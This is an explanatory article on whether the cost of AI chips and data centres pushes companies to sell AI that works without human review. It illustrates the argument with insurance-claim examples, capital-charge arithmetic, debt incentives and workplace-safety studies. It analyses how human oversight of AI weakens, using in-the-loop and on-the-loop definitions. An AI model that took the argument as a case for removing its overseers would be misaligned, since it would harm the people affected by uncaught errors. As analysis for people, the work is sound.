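# How pressure to recover AI capital costs pushes toward reducing human oversight

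## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips in large data centres. Companies spend very large sums on this equipment before they know what the AI will earn, and the chips lose most of their value within a few years. One claim is that the need to earn this money back pushes companies towards AI that works by itself and away from AI that helps a person who checks its work. This matters for safety because many plans for using AI in serious work rely on that person to catch its mistakes.

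### One insurance claim, three ways

A storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours, and the food in the refrigerator spoils. The householder, Laura, claims 250 Australian dollars from her insurer. A person or a software system has to check that her policy covers spoiled food, that the storm happened and that the claim is not fraudulent, and then decide how much to pay.

Laura is an invented customer, but the process is real. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the insurer's staff could take four days or more over a claim like hers, because after a storm they dealt with the bigger losses first. In July 2025 the company gave the routine steps to seven AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own. One agent confirms the cover, another looks up the weather, and others check for fraud and calculate the payout. The last agent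 writes a summary, which an employee reads before deciding whether to pay.

An insurer could also let the AI pay claims without human review. Allianz does this with some pet-insurance claims in Germany. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* explains that software reads the customer's invoice and compares it with the policy, and simple claims can go through with no employee involved. The system passes uncertain cases to a member of staff, and this transfer from the AI to a person is called a hand-off.

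A supervised assistant is AI whose output a person checks before it takes effect, as with the Australian agents. A full replacement is AI that does a task without a person checking each result. Both terms apply to a particular task rather than a whole job or company. Allianz still employs people in Germany to handle doubtful pet claims, but the AI is a full replacement for the invoices that go through without a person checking them.

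Such a system usually involves two kinds of company: the developer, which builds the AI model, and the deployer, here Allianz, which uses it. (European law calls the developer a "provider".) Developers and the firms that rent computing power to them pay for the hardware, but the deployer decides whether an employee reads Laura's claim. The cost of chips can therefore affect that decision only if the pressure passes from one company to another.

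### What the hardware costs

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. AI companies use these assets for training and inference. In training, a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, such as when it reads an invoice. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, while inference continues as long as customers use the model.

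A fixed cost stays the same however much a company produces, while a marginal cost is the extra cost of producing one more unit. A data centre's building and chips are fixed costs. The electricity used to process one more insurance claim is a marginal cost, and it is small by comparison. The owner therefore has good reason to keep the data centre busy.

Depreciation is the fall in an asset's value as it ages or as better equipment comes out. If a machine costs 100 and lasts five years, and the owner spreads the loss evenly, depreciation is 20 a year. The capital charge is the yearly amount that repays an asset over its useful life with a return to those who financed it. If they want 10% a year, the capital charge on this machine is about 26 a year, which the machine has to bring in beyond its running costs. A shorter life raises the charge steeply, to about 40 a year if the machine lasts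 three years.

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. If a chip's owner could resell it for half its price, only the other half is sunk. A company that rents computing power can be in much the same position as an owner if it has signed a take-or-pay contract, which requires it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it.

### Where the person stands

Writers on AI oversight distinguish a human in the loop, who approves each action, from a human on the loop, who watches and steps in only when something looks wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the terms more precisely. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system runs by default but the person can stop it or change its course. The paper compares the first person to a gate and the second to a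 switch.

The employee who decides on Laura's payment is a gate. If the AI paid her automatically while an employee watched a screen and could halt the payment, that employee would be a switch. An employee who read the records at the end of the week would be too late to affect Laura's claim, but Baum and Laux still count this as being on the loop, because the employee can change how the system treats later claims. Full replacement, in which nobody checks each result, is compatible with either of the last two arrangements.

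Companies use the words more loosely. Allianz describes its AI as subject to "human-in-the-loop oversight" but explains that designated people monitor the AI and can intervene. Under the stricter definition, those people are on the loop rather than in it. A promise to keep a human in the loop can therefore cover different arrangements. Even the strict definition sets no standard for the quality of oversight, so on Baum and Laux's account a compulsory signature counts as a gate however routine the signing has become.

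Safety plans rely heavily on this person partly because testing before release is not enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to handle situations nobody has specified in advance, so nobody can list every way the agents might fail. Someone has to judge what an agent is doing while it does it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats human oversight as a safety layer around the AI, in which people monitor the system and intervene when they see a risk. The overseer may override a wrong output or take over a case that is beyond the system's competence.

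The person is also there to answer for the result. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, define meaningful human control as understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. If an insurer wrongly turns Laura down, she can ask who decided and why, and an employee who read the file can reply. Liu and Xu argue that without such a person, it becomes unclear who is responsible.

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The rule starts to apply to one group of these systems in December 2027 and to another in August 2028.

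None of this requires a person to approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. It recommends placing human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing approvals for agents that have proved reliable. A deployer who removes a reviewer may be following this advice, so the removal alone does not show that money was the reason.

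### The chain of four links

The claim about capital costs and oversight is really four claims, each of which leads to the next:

1. Costly hardware creates a need for revenue.
2. That need changes what AI companies sell and how they sell it.
3. Buyers then remove the people who review the AI's work.
4. With fewer or weaker reviewers, more errors go undetected.

Costly hardware puts a company under pressure only if the sales it can already count on fall short of the capital charge and someone minds the shortfall. A company with large profits from another business can carry a loss for years if its shareholders are patient, but one that has borrowed must pay its lenders on fixed dates.

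According to basic economics, needing to recover capital costs should not by itself lead a company to sell a different product. A company wants profit however much its chips cost, and a sunk cost should not change which product or price earns the most. The claim therefore requires the need for revenue to have some effect that the ordinary desire for profit does not, such as shortening the time a company can wait for results or changing the contracts it offers. It also requires that replacing workers entirely earns more than selling AI assistants that people supervise. The argument for this is that a customer who saves a whole salary can pay more than one who saves an hour of an employee's day. Even if that is true of each sale, supervised assistants could earn more in total if many more customers want them.

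Whether buyers then drop the reviewer depends on whether the saving exceeds what they would pay for the extra errors. The borne share of harm is the part of the damage from an error that falls on the deployer. Allianz loses the money if the AI pays Laura too much, but she bears most of the loss if it wrongly refuses her claim and she doesn't complain. An insurer that looked only at its own costs would check the payments but not the refusals. Allianz reports that in Australia it sends potential refusals to experienced staff, so at least one deployer considers more than its immediate costs.

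Buyers may also find full replacement too expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate to make its AI. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more, so the firm often does best to automate only part of the work and leave the rest to people. However, a developer that sells one system to thousands of firms can spread the cost of the last improvements over all of them, which makes more automation worthwhile. "Partial automation" in this model means that people do the work the AI leaves over, which they could do without ever checking the AI's part.

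The last link looks obvious, and some arithmetic shows why it is not. Call the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches the detection rate. If an AI handles *N* cases and gets a share *e* of them wrong, and a reviewer with detection rate *d* looks at every case, the number of errors that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

If the AI gets 30 of 1,000 claims wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 6 through. Without the reviewer, all 30 get through. But if the insurer waits for a better model that gets only 5 wrong, it can dismiss the reviewer and still have fewer undetected errors than before. And if the reviewer was tired and caught only 10% of the original 30 errors, 27 were already getting through, so dismissing the reviewer adds just 3. The link between dismissing reviewers and more undetected errors therefore holds only if the reviewers were catching a good part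 of the errors, the AI has not improved enough to make up for their absence, and no other check catches the same errors.

Oversight can also weaken even if no overseers are removed. The oversight ratio is the number of AI systems, vehicles or cases that one person supervises. If an insurer doubles this ratio, each claim gets half the attention and the detection rate may fall, even though an employee still signs every payment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also weakens oversight. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues insist that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

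The full claim needs all four links, but the last two can hold without the first two because buyers have their own reasons to remove reviewers. Other claims are therefore easy to mistake for this one.

### Lost jobs and cheap AI

Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reports an interview with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Asked whether the investments could pay off without destroying jobs, Hinton replied: "I believe that it can't." In a later discussion reported by Fortune (2025), he said that a main source of the money would be "selling people AI that will do the work of workers much cheaper". In these remarks, Hinton connects the cost of the hardware, the loss of jobs and the low price of AI labour, but he does not say who, if anyone, will check the work.

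Job losses and reduced human oversight can each happen without the other. Suppose an insurer with ten claims handlers brings in a supervised AI assistant, finds that three people can check everything it prepares, and dismisses the other seven. Most of the jobs are gone, but a person still reads every claim. A second insurer keeps all ten handlers but moves them to complicated claims and lets its AI settle small ones without human review. Economists who study automation mostly ask about its effect on jobs. In their standard model, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) summarises it, machines take over some tasks while new tasks appear for people, and the effect on wages depends on which happens faster. The outcome for workers can be good even while oversight gets worse.

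The other argument is harder to distinguish from the claim here, because it also ends with the removal of human review. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of having AI do a task to keep falling, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because it depends on human time. They argue that at some point a firm benefits from using unverified AI, while others bear part of the risk. This argument depends on AI being cheap and doesn't require the firm to have any capital costs to recover.

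Invented prices show how the two pressures differ. Suppose an employee can settle a claim for $10, or check an AI's work on it for $4. If the AI costs $7 a claim, supervised AI costs $11, which is more than the employee alone, so the buyer will either leave the work with the employee or use the AI unchecked. If the AI's price falls to $1, supervised AI costs $5, half as much as the employee, and the buyer can easily afford it. But the check is now four fifths of the bill, which makes it the obvious thing to cut. Dropping it saves $4 a claim at either price, but at $1 the firm will give the AI far more work, and somebody would need to read all of it.

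If AI companies had received their data centres for free, they would have no pressure to recover hardware costs, but the pressure from cheap AI would remain and might grow as the companies passed on the saving. Both pressures can also come from the same data centre. An owner with expensive chips standing idle may cut the price almost to the cost of electricity, since any sale above that helps pay for the chips, so overbuilding can itself make AI cheap. An insurance company's use of AI without human review is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Stronger evidence for pressure from capital costs would be that reviewers disappeared fastest where the supplier had the most debt or unused capacity, even among buyers who paid the same price.

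## What AI hardware must earn

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the four largest spenders on AI hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' forecasts as of the end of October 2026 and puts their capex for that year at $720–740 billion. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Some of this is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, but AI explains most of the growth. The same four companies and Oracle together spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, based on company filings (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

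None of the four has published a spending total for 2027. Amazon says it will spend "meaningfully more", Google expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for the four plus Oracle.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the whole American buildout would cost $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or about 3.6% of American GDP each year. That total covers all the capacity that builders are due to finish by 2032, plus early work on later projects. To reach it, the paper scales up the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much as 170,000 households. Such a campus costs roughly $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for the power supply. Builders may cancel or delay some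 projects, and the estimate is changing quickly, since the total was $8.2 trillion in the paper's March 2026 draft.

Most of this money buys equipment with a short life. Google puts about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest goes into data centres, whose parts last between seven and 40 years. Some sceptical analysts think an AI chip earns good money for only about three years, because Nvidia, the main supplier, releases a better one every year.

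### Who carries the cost

Until recently the large cloud companies, which investors call hyperscalers, paid for their data centres out of the profits of their other businesses, but that is becoming harder. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates after paying for its capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year for the four largest spenders, by Fitzgerald's count, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes the result as a shift from cash to debt.

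Cloud companies and their landlords both owe some of the debt. A property developer or an investment fund builds a data centre, mostly with borrowed money, and leases it to a cloud company for many years. In many cases, debt covers 70 to 80% of the cost of the building and its power supply, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. It will lease them when they open in 2028 and 2029.

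The lenders include banks, bondholders and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to AI-related companies run for 4.7 years on average, so the funds want repayment within roughly the life of a chip. The funds charge these companies about six percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, much the same as they charge other borrowers.

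Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their hardware. Few lenders would finance a large data centre on an unrated developer's promise to pay, so the developer signs a contract with a cloud company, whose good credit supports the loan. An insurer that uses AI to settle claims, for example, pays the developer, which pays the cloud company, which pays a landlord, which pays a lender. If the insurer stops buying, the developer, the cloud company and the landlord still owe whatever their contracts require.

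### From a purchase to a yearly sum

To calculate the capital charge, suppose equipment costs *K*, lasts *n* years and has to give its financiers a yearly return of *r*. A payment of *A* one year from now is worth *A* / (1 + *r*) today, a payment in two years is worth *A* / (1 + *r*)², and so on. The charge is the value of *A* at which all *n* payments together are worth *K*:

*A* = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

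If *K* is $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' forecast for 2026, and the equipment lasts five years with a return of 10%, the charge is about $193 billion a year. In the first year, $73 billion of this is the financiers' return and $120 billion repays what they put in. The return shrinks as the companies repay the debt, and after five years they have paid about $963 billion for $730 billion of equipment.

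Any of the following would cover $193 billion a year:

- about 800 million people paying $20 a month;
- about 80 million people paying $200 a month;
- about 13 million replaced jobs with a wage of $60,000, if the seller of the AI keeps a quarter of each wage.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every dollar reaches the owner of the hardware, although a developer in between has its own costs. The third line depends heavily on the share of the wage that the seller keeps, which competition between sellers would push down. It also depends on how long the hardware lasts:

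| Life of the hardware | Capital charge per year | Jobs needed if the seller keeps 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $294 billion | 49 million | 20 million | 10 million |
| 5 years | $193 billion | 32 million | 13 million | 6 million |
| 6 years | $168 billion | 28 million | 11 million | 6 million |

Lower AI prices therefore make it harder for the seller to recover its hardware costs. If competition cuts the seller's share of each replaced worker's wages from a quarter to a tenth, its AI has to replace two and a half times as many workers to raise the same sum.

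The illustration leaves out electricity and staff, which would raise the total, and the longer life of buildings, which would lower it. The investment bank Goldman Sachs assumes that 30% of the spending goes on land and buildings that last 15 years, which lowers the charge to about $164 billion. Goldman also puts the yearly cost of running a data centre at about 2% of the cost of building it, which adds about $15 billion. With both corrections, the total is about $178 billion, close to the simple figure, but it still excludes tax, research and the cost of finding customers.

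More seriously, the $193 billion covers only one year of purchases. If the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, that equipment will add another $264 billion a year, bringing the annual total to about $457 billion.

### Estimates of the gap

Several economists have compared what AI hardware must earn with what it earns now. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have together spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and received $277 billion in revenue from it. Much of the equipment is new and has years of use left, so the difference of nearly a trillion dollars is not a loss. The paper also estimates how much the equipment still has to earn, which is a more useful figure.

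The calculation takes the spending as given and works out how much revenue would justify it, counting later revenue as worth less than earlier revenue. It assumes that chips earn money for five to six years. The six companies would need $2.4 trillion over the next six years to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. In the next year they would need $520–850 billion, about three to four and a half times what they earned this year. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, notes that the calculation assumes no meaningful rise in the cost of capital, although interest rates are going up.

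Goldman Sachs is more optimistic. 赵 (Zhao), in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, a Chinese account of the bank's September 2026 report, sets out the calculation. Goldman expects the same six companies to spend $1.73 trillion in 2026 and 2027 and asks what that equipment must earn in 2028–2030. It gives computing equipment a life of five years. The yearly bill has three parts:

- $276 billion of depreciation;
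- about $35 billion of running costs;
- $164 billion of profit before tax.

The total is about $475 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion over the three years. The capital charge formula gives a similar figure for the same spending, $457 billion a year.

Goldman describes the profit as a 15% return. *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？* (张, Zhang) explains that the bank divides the profit by the two years' average spending, not the total. After tax, the profit is about 7.5% of the full $1.73 trillion. The smaller base is defensible because equipment loses value every year, and on average only about half of the original sum is still tied up in it. An investor who wanted 15% on the whole amount would need revenue of about $1.9 trillion over the three years.

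Even with no profit, Goldman's figure is still $920 billion, or about $307 billion a year. Estimates by Bernstein and Cummings imply the six companies' AI revenue this year is around $180 billion. If chips last three years instead of five, depreciation alone rises by about $160 billion a year.

The largest estimates extend to 2030. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that several analysts independently concluded that AI would need to bring in $2.4–3.0 trillion of revenue a year by then. Goldman's figure is much lower, mainly because it covers only two years of purchases. The bank expects another $4.14 trillion of spending in 2028–2030 but does not include the return needed on it. At 10% over five years, that equipment would need to earn about $1.1 trillion a year, which accounts for about half the gap between the estimates. Companies could still decide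 not to spend this money, so the larger figure describes what their plans require. The amount they need to recover on equipment they have already bought is much smaller.

### The 250 million jobs

In October 2026, the press article *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026) reported that earning back the cost of AI infrastructure might require replacing 250 million jobs. The United States has only 159 million payroll jobs. The 250 million estimate comes from a post on a technology website, *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026), which says that AI companies need $2.5 trillion a year to justify today's spending.

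*AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs* (Blake, 2026) gives the assumed wage as $100,000. Revenue of $2.5 trillion from 250 million jobs is $10,000 a job, so the AI companies keep a tenth of each wage. Ivezic also gives a figure of 25 million jobs, which is correct if they keep the whole wage. If they keep a quarter, the figure is 100 million. The 250 million figure is therefore at the high end of a range that depends mostly on the share kept, which is a guess.

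Ivezic's figure of $2.5 trillion a year is too high for the hardware that already exists, though it fits the estimates for 2030, which include spending that companies have only planned. Collins puts the cost of AI infrastructure so far at $1.5 trillion. Recovering that over five years at 10% would take about $400 billion a year. An annual capital charge of $2.5 trillion would require about $9.5 trillion of equipment.

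Comparing the result with the American workforce is also misleading, because AI companies sell worldwide. Above all, the calculation assumes that every dollar comes from replacing a worker, but some revenue will come from subscriptions, advertising and tools that make employees faster. Converting a revenue target into jobs, as in the illustration above with 13 million jobs, gives a sense of the target's size, but it doesn't show that companies must replace jobs to reach it.

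### One developer's accounts

In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus to sell its shares. The prospectus describes in unusual detail a company that rents most of its computing power.

The size of Anthropic's commitments depends on which contracts are counted. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts worth $630 billion. The part Anthropic cannot cancel matters more for the pressure it faces than the total does. Tully puts this take-or-pay part at $441 billion, or 70% of the $630 billion.

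Most of Anthropic's customers have made no such promise. They pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales. It says in its prospectus that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. Lawyers fill this part of a prospectus with possible risks, so the sentence does not prove that managers feel the pressure every day, but the developer does clearly state that its hardware contracts create a need for revenue. Anthropic has also begun to offer lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which passes part of the commitment on to them.

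The company's current results are much better than those commitments might suggest. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. Nearly all of its reported $80 billion loss came from a change in the accounting value of notes that convert into shares. Excluding that change and some other items, including share-based pay, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Tully expected the share sale to bring in another $100 billion. By contrast, Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and OpenAI lost $1.60, according to Bernstein and Cummings.

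New shareholders in Anthropic will have limited power to demand quick returns. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest can elect most of the board. Impatient shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again.

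According to the accounts, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing to serve its customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and developing future models. Serving customers is therefore very profitable by itself, and the company needs that profit mainly to pay for research.

Enormous training runs probably account for only a small part of the research money. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that outsiders have usually overestimated these runs, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the rough assumptions that a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. A dozen such runs would use less than a fifth of the $9.7 billion. Most of the rest presumably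 goes to experiments and unreleased models.

A developer whose sales disappoint could ease some of the pressure from its hardware costs by running fewer experiments and using the same chips to serve customers. But it would still owe the same amount under its take-or-pay contracts, and if it fell behind in research, it could lose customers to a rival with a better model.

### Firms with customers waiting

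Some companies are currently under little pressure to find revenue because they can sell everything they have. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business grew by 48% in the third quarter of 2026 and that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

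By mid-2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had signed cloud contracts for about $1.69 trillion of future business. Goldman calculates that their spending in 2026 and 2027 requires revenue of about $1 trillion in 2028–2030, or 59% of that amount. Amazon says its servers pay for themselves in about three years and then earn money for another two or three. Zhao cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that renting out a gigawatt of chips brings in about $23 billion a year, twice what Goldman's target requires. Both banks think revenue will cover the spending if prices stay near their current level, though there are already signs that prices are falling.

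These orders are less secure than they look, because a large part comes from a few developers, who can pay only as long as investors keep funding them. Anthropic alone has promised at least $390 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Such commitments give cloud companies some of their confidence, but they also put developers under pressure to earn revenue. If the developers cannot pay, the cloud companies will have to find that revenue elsewhere.

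Oracle is the most exposed of the large companies. It had nearly $130 billion of debt and had agreed to $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to figures from the technology writer Ed Zitron in Fortune (2026). Its cash flow for the financial year was negative $23.7 billion, and it needs OpenAI to spend the $300 billion it has promised on time. Microsoft, by contrast, has customers waiting for capacity, so it can fill its data centres whether or not those customers keep people to check the AI's work.

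## Why money already spent can still change decisions

Oracle's debts leave it more exposed than Microsoft, but they don't necessarily give it a stronger reason to sell AI that nobody checks. Both companies want as much profit as they can get, and choosing one product over another won't recover what either has already spent.

### The sunk-cost objection

Suppose a company owns a data centre and uses it to settle claims for insurers. If employees check the AI's work, the company earns $500 million a year after paying for staff, electricity and mistakes. If it drops the checks, it earns $520 million, because the salaries it saves slightly exceed the cost of the extra errors. Call these earnings *G* and the capital charge *F*. The company gains by dropping the checks if

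*G*(without checks) − *F* > *G*(with checks) − *F*

*F* is the same on both sides, so it cancels. If the data centre cost $1 billion and lasts five years, the charge at 10% is about $264 million a year, and the company's annual profit is $256 million without the checks or $236 million with them. If the data centre cost $100 billion, the company loses about $25.9 billion a year with or without the checks. In both cases, dropping the checks improves the annual result by $20 million.

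By the same argument, however much the company had spent on hardware, it would be foolish to drop the checks if the resulting mistakes drove away so many customers that it earned only $480 million. On this view, the cost of the hardware doesn't explain why a company keeps or reduces oversight.

This reasoning is correct if the company can borrow against its future profits, its owners bear all of its losses, its managers care about its long-run value, and the hardware already exists when the company chooses what to sell. If any of these conditions is not met, the capital charge can affect the decision.

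### Debt and the risk of default

A company that cannot borrow more has to pay its lenders out of this year's cash. Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw argue in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that a company short of cash may turn down even a safety measure that would more than repay its cost. In *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety that such companies often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims".

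Debt can also make a bad gamble attractive to shareholders, who lose nothing more once the company is bankrupt. In an invented example, a company earns 97 if it keeps its reviewers. Without them, it usually earns 110 but has a 20% chance of a serious error that leaves it with 20.

| | Company earns | Shareholders get if it owes 20 | Shareholders get if it owes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reviewers | 97 | 77 | 0 |
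| Without reviewers, no serious error (80%) | 110 | 90 | 10 |
| Without reviewers, serious error (20%) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Without reviewers, on average | 92 | 72 | 8 |

Dropping the reviewers makes the company worth less on average. Shareholders still prefer to drop them if the company owes 100, because the lenders bear most of the loss when things go wrong.

Neither effect is likely in a company that has plenty of cash or whose lenders will renew its loans. Lenders can also forbid the gamble if they notice it. In AI, some of the heaviest borrowers are companies that rent out data centres, and they have no say in whether an insurer has people review its claims.

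### Injuries at indebted companies

Cohn and Wardlaw tested how company debt affected American workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009. They matched a government survey of injuries to the accounts of 2,251 listed companies, producing 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces. Their main test used the workplaces that appeared more than once and compared each with itself over time, accounting for wider changes in its industry and state.

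When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical difference between companies in the sample, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher. About four in every hundred employees were injured each year, so the first figure means roughly one more injury a year for every 430 employees. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. But the amount of cash a company held made no clear difference when each workplace was compared with itself over time, and Cohn and Wardlaw do not consider this test strong evidence of cause.

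They therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad;
- the 2007–2008 credit crisis, which hurt companies whose loans were about to fall due;
- swings in the oil price, which changed the cash available to other businesses owned by oil producers.

Injury rates fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. A large change in cash flow (one standard deviation) moved injury rates by 8–12%. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies, and in the credit-crisis test the two groups' injury rates were following different trends before the crisis. Still, a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

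Pressure from lenders can have a similar effect. Lenders gain more control over a company when it breaks a covenant, which is a condition in a loan, such as a limit on debt. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety for ordinary employees got worse when lenders used this control to press for cost cuts.

Other results point the opposite way. Cohn and Wardlaw discuss an earlier study by Filer and Golbe that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though its sample was small and it did not account for lasting differences between companies. Private equity buyouts, in which an investment fund buys a company largely with borrowed money, provide stronger counterevidence. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, followed 244 listed American companies through such buyouts. Injuries per employee fell by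 11–15% compared with similar workplaces. They fell less where the buyout involved more debt, which fits the earlier finding that more debt goes with more injuries, but other changes outweighed the effect of the debt. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, which covers 56,000 Dutch employees, reports no evidence that buyouts harmed their health.

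### Thin profits and busy years

Airlines have expensive aircraft to pay for and a strong interest in avoiding crashes. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, comparing each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. If profits had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so it does not simply reflect some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety.

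Smaller airlines accounted for most of the effect, and there was no clear link for the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money or may face stricter inspection. The study is also weaker evidence about capital costs than it seems, because the operating margin leaves out interest payments. When Rose added a measure of how easily airlines could pay their interest, medium-sized airlines that could pay more easily reported fewer hazardous incidents, but small airlines that could do so reported more.

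The gamble in the table above would matter most for companies close to bankruptcy. Cohn and Wardlaw report that Dionne and colleagues found some evidence of this among airlines, where debt affected accidents only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets.

Safety can worsen when business is good as well as when finances are poor. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used three decades of world prices for 16 metals to study American mines. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. Higher prices bring in cash, but they also increase the revenue lost for every hour spent on training or maintenance. To separate the two effects, the study examined mines whose parent company also mined a different metal. When the price of the other metal rose, the parent had more cash but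 no new reason to rush production at the first mine, and injuries there fell.

Both effects could occur in AI. A developer with idle chips and large bills may lack the money for careful checking. A cloud company with customers waiting has the money, but it loses a sale every time checking causes a delay. Microsoft's full data centres therefore protect it from debt pressure, but it still has a financial reason to check less.

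### Take-or-pay contracts

A take-or-pay contract commits a company to a payment it cannot avoid. That payment works like a sunk cost, so it does not by itself favour one product over another. But the contract makes each extra hour of computing free until the company has used the amount it promised to buy.

Suppose a developer can sell either a supervised assistant for $2 a claim or an unsupervised agent for $3.50 a claim. The assistant uses $1 of computing per claim, and the agent, which works longer, uses $3. If the developer rents computing by the hour, it makes $1 on the assistant and 50 cents on the agent, so it prefers the assistant. If it has already paid for the computing and the chips are idle, it makes $2 on the assistant and $3.50 on the agent. Paying in advance reverses the developer's preference because the agent uses more computing, which now costs nothing extra, and less human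 labour.

The effect disappears when the chips are fully used, because the agent then takes up capacity that could have served three claims through the assistant and brought in $6. It also disappears if the developer can resell the capacity or leave the contract. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89%…* (2026), Anthropic can end its minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. The article does not list weak demand for AI as a reason Anthropic could end them. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

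### The next round of money

A company that spends more than it earns must keep persuading investors to pay the difference. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in July 2026 to expect $278 billion of negative cash flow. If new investors want fast growth, the company may choose a product that sells quickly over one that would earn more in the long run. The hardware bill matters because it determines how soon the company runs out of money.

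Investor confidence can also be self-fulfilling. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which high share prices encourage investment in AI, and the investment eventually justifies the prices. If investors lose confidence, investment can fall back to a low level. A developer in such an economy would have good reason to avoid disappointing news, including news that customers still need people to check its AI.

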